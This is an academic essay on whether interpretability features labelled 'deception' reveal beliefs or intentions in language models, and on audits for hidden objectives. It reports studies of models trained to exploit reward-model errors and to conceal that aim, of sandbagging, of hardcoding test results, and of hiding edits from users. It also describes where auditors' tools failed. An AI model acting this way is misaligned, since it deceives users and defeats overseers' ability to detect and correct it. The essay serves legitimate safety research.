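None of this shows that a feature was part of an intention. The same SAE also has a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and few readers would take its activity as proof that the model feels guilty. Labels that mention manipulation deserve the same caution.

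### Beliefs and intentions

Before researchers can say that a model lied, they need some evidence of what it believed. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for an internal state that marks claims as true or false, and give four criteria for treating it as belief-like:

- Accuracy: the state mostly marks true claims as true, on subjects that we would expect the model to know about.
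- Coherence: the marks fit together, so that a claim and its negation don't both count as true.
- Uniformity: the model marks truth in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the marks help to determine what the model outputs.

A state can meet each criterion to different degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Suppose we want to know whether a model in the party game believes that it is a Slug. The candidate state should change when the game gives the model the other role, and it shouldn't also mark "I am a Snail" as true. The same way of marking truth should work for claims about capital cities. And if we change the state so that it marks the model as a Snail, the model should play like one, for instance by voting with the other Snails.

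With a state like this, researchers could detect a lie by comparing what the model believes with what it says, and wouldn't need a deception feature. Many attempts at lie detection already work this way. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open that language models may have no state that meets the criteria. If so, they think it wouldn't be very useful to talk about the models' beliefs.

Attributing an intention to a model also requires evidence from its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that having beliefs, desires and intentions takes both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They found strong evidence that language models have representations, but inconclusive evidence about dispositions, because it was unclear whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as pursuing a goal. They were writing about the chatbots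 of 2024, and a newer model that takes several steps to hide an edit provides more behaviour to examine.

We could test for an intention to deceive by changing what deception would achieve. Suppose a model hides its edits from the change history. If it stops when nobody can read the history, and tries another method when the first one fails, it is behaving as if it intends to keep someone from finding out. Researchers could then suppress a feature and see whether both behaviours disappear. If suppressing it removes only one way of hiding edits, the feature is probably part of that method rather than the intention to deceive.

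Chalmers's approach lets researchers do this without first settling whether the model has a mind. He proposes a broader notion of attitude, on which even a thermostat has a goal. But he doubts that SAEs, as researchers have used them so far, reveal attitudes such as goals. Researchers may find a feature for deceit and another for the user without showing whether the model combines them into a proposition, or whether it has that proposition as a goal. No published result on a labelled deception feature comes close to showing either.

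### A disposition with no feature of its own

A model could also be disposed to deceive even if none of its features represents deception. Chalmers observes that sycophancy is a trait, and someone can flatter people constantly without having the concept of sycophancy. He takes the feature labelled "sycophancy" to be active when Claude itself is sycophantic, but the examples that Templeton and colleagues published show characters flattering emperors and masters. Here too, a label based on other people's behaviour is easy to mistake for a description of the model.

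The philosopher Daniel Dennett said that a system represents something tacitly if it behaves accordingly even though no part of it stands for that thing. When a chess program prefers a move because a search through thousands of positions favours it, there may be no single state that stands for the reason. Similarly, a model might mislead users through many small habits, such as agreeing with them, leaving out bad news and sounding confident. Each habit might have its own feature, but none of these would be a feature for deception.

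If so, a complete catalogue of features wouldn't guarantee that a model is honest. Researchers can use features to find examples of worrying behaviour, but they can't treat the absence of an active deception feature as evidence of safety.

How likely a deceptive model is to represent what the user believes depends on the kind of deception. A habit of flattery doesn't require it. But to hide an edit from a particular person, the model has to keep track of what it did, what that person can see and what would make them suspicious, which is hard to do in unfamiliar situations without some internal states that carry this information. Those states might be better targets than a feature labelled "deception", although they would also be active in a model that honestly keeps track of what its users know.

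### Where indeterminacy comes in

Researchers can explain all the failures so far without assuming that content is indeterminate. The features that were inactive during lies probably have labels that are too broad, and "concealment" would be the wrong label for a feature that responds to compliments. For the features in Claude Mythos Preview, the concept reading is plausible, the signal reading lacks error rates, and the intention reading has hardly any evidence. Better experiments could change each of these verdicts.

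Even on the topic reading, it may be indeterminate whether the feature represents "words of deceit" or "someone deceives someone". Indeterminacy could matter more for intentions. A model might learn to give confident false answers because its raters preferred them. It might aim to make people believe the answers, or only to write the kind of answer that raters like, with false beliefs as a side effect. In the second case it doesn't deceive anyone on the standard definition, which requires the false belief to be caused intentionally.

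Researchers could test whether the model aims to make users believe something false by telling it that the user already knows the answer is false. If it then reliably stops giving such answers, that is evidence that it has this aim, and if it reliably continues, that is evidence that it doesn't. But its behaviour might instead change with trivial differences in wording. Training never rewarded this aim over the alternative, so there may be no further fact about which one the model has. Under the supervaluation rule, "the model intends to deceive its users" would then be neither true nor false. Its developers could still truthfully report that it gives users false answers, and they would have good reason to stop it under either interpretation.

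## Whether rival labels matter in an audit for hidden objectives

An auditor may need to know why a model behaves well even if it does so in every test. Two labels for the same feature could suggest different reasons, one harmless and one alarming. Whether the choice between them matters depends partly on how auditors use labels. The most detailed evidence comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a model and had four teams look for it.

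### A model that tries to please reward models

Developers often train chat models on scores from a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings of answers. Reward models make errors, and a chat model that knows about these errors could learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that does whatever it believes reward models rate highly, even when it knows that users wouldn't want it. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in three stages:

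1. Documents. The model learned from 522,670 invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that had found 52 errors in reward models. According to these documents, reward models like chocolate in recipes even when it doesn't belong there, and they mark down health advice that tells people to see a doctor.
2. Demonstrations. The model learned to imitate about 74,000 answers, more than half of which exploited at least one of 47 of these errors.
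3. Reinforcement learning. The model wrote its own answers, and a simulated reward model gave higher scores to those that exploited the same 47 errors.

The researchers held out the other five errors from the last two stages. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to Spanish answers that mention a colour, poems followed by extra rhymes about the task, Chinese answers that compliment the user, and discussions of law that end by telling the user to call 911 about any crime they have seen. They also give lower scores to discussions of the environment that mention climate change.

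A model could learn 47 separate habits without any aim that connects them, so the held-out errors were used to test for such an aim. When a held-out error was relevant, the original model's answers fitted it 17% of the time, compared with 45% for the fully trained model. A comparison model trained without the documents about reward models reached only 20%, so most of the increase depended on those documents. A few demonstrations of held-out behaviours had slipped through the filter, but the rate also rose in a version trained without demonstrations.

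In another test, the researchers showed the model a news article about a new error, such as a fondness for the word "riveting", and then asked it about something else. After training, the model was more likely to adopt the behaviour if the article attributed the preference to reward models rather than to, say, mathematicians.

The researchers also trained the model to hide its objective. One of the 47 reward-model errors was giving very low scores to answers in which a model admits that flaws in training affected it. During reinforcement learning, a quarter of the prompts were designed to make the model reveal its objective, and it lost points whenever it did. On new prompts of this kind, the share of answers that discussed reward-model errors fell from 39% to 3%.

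### How the four teams searched

The teams knew only that the model might have concerning behaviours. To succeed, a team had to explain that the model added extra rhymes after poems because it was exploiting errors in the reward model, and list more than 90% of those errors.

Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, as a developer's own auditors would. The main sample contained 4.5 million sequences of text, and only about 450 of them (0.01%) came from the invented documents. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model knew about the errors.

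| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours with someone working | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | SAE features and forced openings | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, data, no SAEs | Forced openings and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | Not found | 14+ | 70+ |

A researcher on Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features active on the final full stop. After going through almost 200 of them, the researcher found one that was also active on the invented documents.

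Team 2 first chatted with the model and noticed that it often added irrelevant things to its answers, such as film recommendations. They found a feature that was active at these abrupt changes of topic, then looked at features with similar directions. One of these led them to training examples in which the model's private planning notes had been left in by mistake. The team used the tag around these notes to write the start of an answer and let the model continue, which revealed more odd behaviours. When they gave the model a list of these behaviours, the eighth most active feature was one for reward-model errors.

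Team 3 forced the model to begin with a private note about what it should remember not to mention. Some continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for these terms when a search for a fictional name, Carlos Mendoza, happened to bring up one of the documents.

Team 4 never found the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Without the data, it couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model to produce each odd behaviour directly.

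### Whether the feature needed the right label

Teams 1 and 2 succeeded because a feature led them to incriminating data, and they don't seem to have needed the right label for the feature. The training passages that activated it most strongly stated the errors outright. Those passages would have been just as informative if the best label had been "unintended behaviour in AI systems" or "surprising studies of AI". Once a team had the documents, it could get the full list of errors by reading on or by asking the model. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for a wider audience, calls finding this data the key breakthrough.

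A bad label could still have slowed the teams down. Their software could write labels on request, and an auditor with hundreds of active features to inspect might skip one labelled "scientific studies". But the label only had to be good enough to make someone read the passages.

It is also unclear whether Team 1's feature revealed anything that the model was hiding. Marks and colleagues later used the team's sentence as a query for semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to the query. One of the invented documents ranked 20th. The search used a small separate model, not the audited one, so it can't have uncovered anything the audited model was hiding. The feature may have been active only because the sentence and the documents both discuss AI systems that misbehave.

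The researchers found better evidence when they gave the model a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Anthropic explains that using such a recipe as a search query only brings up other recipes. But in an SAE trained after the game, a feature for reward-model errors was the 18th most active of a million on this recipe. The recipe doesn't mention AI, so a shared topic can't explain why the feature was active. The model seems to connect its own use of chocolate with what it has read about reward models.

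### Eight techniques compared

Marks and colleagues tested eight techniques after the game, when they already knew what to look for.

| Technique | Result |
|---|---|
| Keyword search of the training data | Half of the documents containing "AI model" were invented ones, but fewer than 1 in 400 of those containing "movie" and "recommend" |
| Semantic search of the training data | Often worked for descriptions of the behaviours, but usually failed for examples of them |
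| Forcing the opening of an answer | 11% of answers to one such prompt mentioned reward models or the training that uses them |
| Having the model write as someone other than the assistant | It revealed the errors in 1.2% of conversations when it wrote the user's messages, and in 11.4% of texts about the assistant |
| Inspecting active features | Found features for reward-model errors from both descriptions and examples |
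| Finding features that affect a behaviour | Worked best with strong interventions, and only if the researchers ignored whether the effect was positive or negative |
| Inspecting features that are active at the marker for the assistant's turn | 83 features were active at more than 90% of these markers, and two of them concerned reward-model errors |
| Adding random noise to activations | Fewer than 1% of answers revealed the objective |

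Several of these techniques probably worked so well because the training data stated the errors explicitly. A real objective might arise from many examples, with no document describing it. An auditor would then have no such document to find and would depend more on judging what a feature represents.

Four teams are also too few to rank the techniques. A colleague who tried out the game on a prototype of the model, with the same access as Teams 1 and 2, hadn't found the objective after nine hours.

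### Whether interpretability tools helped in later audits

In two later studies, interpretability tools gave auditors less help. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can tell when a model conceals its abilities. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and another team had to identify which ones did. The auditors used transcripts, prompts and probes for deception, and classified only one of the five correctly, wrongly accusing all three harmless models.

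The probes indicated deception in one of the underperforming models. But they also responded to harmless habits that the opposing team had trained into the models, such as double negatives. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers. The results looked promising, but weren't strong evidence that the auditors could have won with SAEs.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made larger comparisons possible by using an AI agent as the auditor. It used 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses each time. The guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of investigations when the agent could only chat with the model. The best tool, which had the model continue many different texts outside the chat format, raised this to 58%. SAEs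 gave little benefit on any type of model.

The agent had no training data to search, so the wording of the features' labels mattered more than it had for Teams 1 and 2. The labels helped in one case, where a model was hostile to AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 investigations without SAEs and in 8 of 16 with them. The labels mentioned AI governance and regulation, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes.

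In another case, a relevant label didn't help. A model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. One of its active features was labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues comment that checking a hypothesis against evidence is easier than thinking of the right one.

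This matters for evaluating labels. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a study of models with planted behaviours, a language model is told the behaviour and judges whether each SAE label is relevant to it. Such a judge would probably count the programming label as a success, even though the label didn't help an agent that hadn't been told the behaviour.

The results also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether such results carry over to behaviours nobody planted. Audits of commercial models such as Claude Mythos Preview deal with such behaviours, but nobody has a complete list of what the auditors should have found.

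### Two labels that fit every activation

None of these studies compared two rival labels for a single feature, so an invented example has to show when the choice matters. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model is trying to please reward models, but has found no incriminating documents. She finds a feature that is active on 10,000 good answers and inactive on 10,000 bad ones. Two labels fit all 20,000 results:

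- "helpful, well-written answers" (the helpfulness label, $H$);
- "answers that reward models rate highly" (the reward label, $R$).

Both fit because reward models usually do give high ratings to helpful, well-written answers. Bayes' rule says how far the results $d_1, \dots, d_n$ should change the odds between the labels. If the results are independent given the label, then

$$\frac{P(R \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)}{P(H \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(H)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(d_i \mid R)}{P(d_i \mid H)}$$

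Each factor in the product compares how strongly the two labels predicted one result. Here they predicted every result equally strongly, so every factor is 1 and the product is 1. If the odds of the reward label were 1 to 9 before the audit, they are still 1 to 9 after 20,000 results, and more results like these wouldn't change them. The results can make the auditor more confident that one of these two labels is right, rather than "long answers", but she can't use them to determine which.

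To test rival labels, an auditor needs a passage that one label fits and the other doesn't. For the model that Marks and colleagues trained, one of the held-out errors would provide such a passage. An answer about a rental contract that ends by telling the user to call 911 isn't well written, but the model was trained on text saying that reward models score such endings highly. A recipe with chocolate would be a weaker test, because training rewarded the model for adding chocolate, and the model might now treat chocolate as part of a good recipe.

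Suppose, with invented numbers, that a held-out error activates the feature with probability 0.8 if the reward label is right and 0.1 if the helpfulness label is right. Then an active feature multiplies the odds of the reward label over the helpfulness label by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and an inactive one multiplies them by 0.2/0.9 = 2/9.

| Result | Odds of the reward label | Probability of the reward label |
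|---|---|---|
| No test | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| Active in one test | 8 to 9 | 0.47 |
| Active in two tests | 64 to 9 | 0.88 |
| Active in one test, inactive in another | 16 to 81 | 0.16 |
| Inactive in one test | 2 to 81 | 0.02 |

Two well-chosen passages can therefore do what 20,000 others couldn't, if the tests are independent. Another legal answer ending with advice to call 911 would largely repeat the first test. If its result were certain to match the first, the probability would stay at 0.47. A compliment in Chinese would be a better second test because it exploits a different error.

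The calculation also leaves out any label that the auditor hasn't thought of. "Abrupt changes of topic" would predict activity on the 911 ending too, and Team 2 did find a feature of that kind. As a control, the auditor could adapt the test with news articles by showing the model an article about a preference for the word "riveting", followed by an answer that contains the word. The reward label predicts more activity if the article attributes the preference to reward models than if it attributes it to mathematicians, while "abrupt changes of topic" predicts no difference.

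Even if the reward label passes these tests, "answers that the model believes reward models rate highly" would be more accurate, because the 52 errors are fictional and real reward models penalise answers that exploit them. Marks and colleagues draw a related distinction about the model's aim. One employee might want to do several things that her boss happens to like, while another might want to do whatever her boss likes. Only the second will change what she does if the boss's tastes change. The trained model resembles the second employee, because it also exploits errors that it has only just read about.

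### When the labels agree only on observed inputs

At level (a), two labels agree on every input so far but not on every possible input, and this difference can determine the audit's result. If the reward label is right, the model may start exploiting new reward-model errors as soon as it learns about them. Suppose for simplicity that the model aims for what reward models score highly exactly when the reward label is right, although a model could represent this without aiming for it.

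Suppose also that releasing a model with this objective would do four times as much harm as needlessly delaying a harmless one, and that the right decision does no harm. The auditor should then delay the release if the odds that the reward label is correct are above 1 to 4. At odds of 1 to 9 she would release the model, with an expected harm of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 times that of a needless delay.

With one test, she delays if the feature is active and releases the model if it isn't. Her expected cost is now

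$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 4 = 0.17$$

The first term is the loss from delaying a harmless model because of a false alarm, and the second is the loss from releasing a harmful model that the test missed. On average, the test reduces the total loss by the equivalent of 0.23 delays, so it is worth running if the work involved is a smaller burden than that. It almost certainly is, since the work consists of writing one passage and running it through the model.

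If a mistaken release were instead 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the auditor should delay whenever the odds are above 1 to 100. One test can't change her decision, because even an inactive feature leaves the odds at 2 to 81. But if the feature stays inactive in two tests, the odds fall to 4 to 729, and she can release the model.

### When only interventions can separate the labels

At level (b), two labels agree on every input the model could take in. For example, a model might treat reward models as perfect judges of helpfulness, and no text could persuade it otherwise. It would expect reward models to give high scores to exactly the answers it considers helpful, so no passage could separate the helpfulness label from the reward label.

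An intervention might still do so. A researcher could alter the internal states that carry the model's information about reward models, so that the model treats reward models as preferring short answers. If the feature then becomes active on short but unhelpful answers, the reward label is better supported.

The difference between the reward label and the helpfulness label doesn't matter to someone who will use the model exactly as it is, because both predict the same answers. It matters if developers plan to train the model further. Suppose the new training teaches the model that reward models make errors. If the reward label is right, the feature should then become active on answers that exploit those errors, and the model may begin to write such answers. The helpfulness label gives no reason to expect this.

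In practice, the results of interventions can be hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues measured how much a feature promotes a piece of text $C$ after a prompt $P$ by comparing two interventions:

$$SE = \log p\big(C \mid P,\ f \to (1+\alpha) f\big) - \log p\big(C \mid P,\ f \to (1-\alpha) f\big)$$

Here $f$ is the feature's natural strength and $\alpha$ sets the size of the intervention. A positive result means that strengthening the feature makes the text more likely. The results for chocolate in an omelette were positive, as we would expect from the reward label. But for a compliment in Chinese, a feature for reward-model errors had the third-largest effect among a million features, and strengthening it made the compliment less likely.

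The researchers found several such reversals and couldn't explain them. An auditor who saw only the result for Chinese might conclude that the feature suppresses the behaviour. The researchers' stronger setting, $\alpha = 4$, also compares the feature at five times its natural strength with the feature at minus three times, and SAE features never have negative strengths in normal use.

### When no test can separate the labels

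Suppose the feature is active in both tests with held-out errors, but a colleague still defends the helpfulness label. He says that the feature represents helpful, well-written answers, and that its activation is a mistake whenever an answer exploits an error that the model believes reward models make. With this exception added, the helpfulness label can be used to predict everything that the reward label can, including the result of every intervention, so the two labels now agree at level (c).

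The amended helpfulness label and the reward label still differ on which activations are errors. The feature's activation on the 911 ending is an error under the first label but correct under the second.

The rival labels may also differ in whether we should call the model dishonest. Suppose the model says that it added the ending to be helpful. Under the amended label, it may believe this and be mistaken, but under the reward label, it seems to know that the ending doesn't help and to be hiding its reason. Researchers could choose between the labels if some other internal state showed what the model believes, so at level (c) we have to assume that no state does.

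On some theories of content, training history could still favour the reward label, since the training rewarded the model for exploiting errors. The auditor would then know which label is true, but she couldn't make any new predictions about the model. If no fact favours either label, it doesn't make sense to give them prior odds of 1 to 9, because she has nothing to be uncertain about.

Most of an auditor's decisions pass the same-verdict test here. Whether she should release the model, restrict it or recommend more training depends on what it will do, and the rival labels imply the same behaviour. The choice of label also doesn't affect whether the model has a hidden objective, at least as Marks and colleagues define one, because their definition doesn't depend on what a feature represents. A model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across a wide variety of settings,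 including new ones, and the objective is hidden if the model generally doesn't disclose it when asked.

The main exception is a decision that depends on the word "dishonest". A company's policy might forbid releasing dishonest models but allow releasing mistaken ones with a warning. The two labels then lead to different decisions, and no test can show the auditor which is right. Under the supervaluation rule, "this model is dishonest" is neither true nor false, so the policy doesn't determine whether the company can release the model. The company could replace the word with a description of the conduct it wants to rule out, such as giving users explanations that omit something the model reliably acts on.

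Lying to users may wrong them in a way that an honest mistake doesn't, even if the results are the same, and this would make the difference morally important. But if there is no fact about whether the model lied, an auditor can't report either that it lied or that it only made a mistake.

### What readers infer from the wording

Readers of the auditor's report may know only the label. The amended helpfulness label agrees with the reward label only because of its long exception, which wouldn't fit in a label of a few words. Someone summarizing the report would probably shorten the amended label back to "helpful, well-written answers".

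A manager who reads this would expect the feature to be inactive on the 911 ending and might see no reason to delay the release. If the summary said "answers that reward models rate highly", the same manager might ask for more tests. The model and the evidence are the same in both cases, so the wording alone would change the decision. Sheshadri and colleagues' programming example suggests that investigators can follow a label's wording too closely, although it didn't test rival labels. The agent asked about the topic in the label but didn't consider what the model might be doing wrong within that topic.

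Mahale proposes that an explanation is fit to file in a regulatory document only if a large enough share of reasonable analyses lead to the same statement. The most lenient version of this standard requires 80%, but in his study of GPT-2 small the most common statement reached only 41%. An auditor could apply a similar standard to labels by having several people label a feature independently and checking whether they agree. This would catch labels that depend on who wrote them, but would miss an exception that everyone leaves out to save space.

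Publishing the predictions along with the label would be safer. For the invented feature, the auditor could write: "Active on helpful, well-written answers, and on answers that exploit errors the model believes reward models make, even when this makes the answer worse." She could add how often the feature was active in each test. Her colleague could accept all of this and still defend the helpfulness label, and the manager would learn about the 911 ending whichever label the auditor and her colleague preferred.
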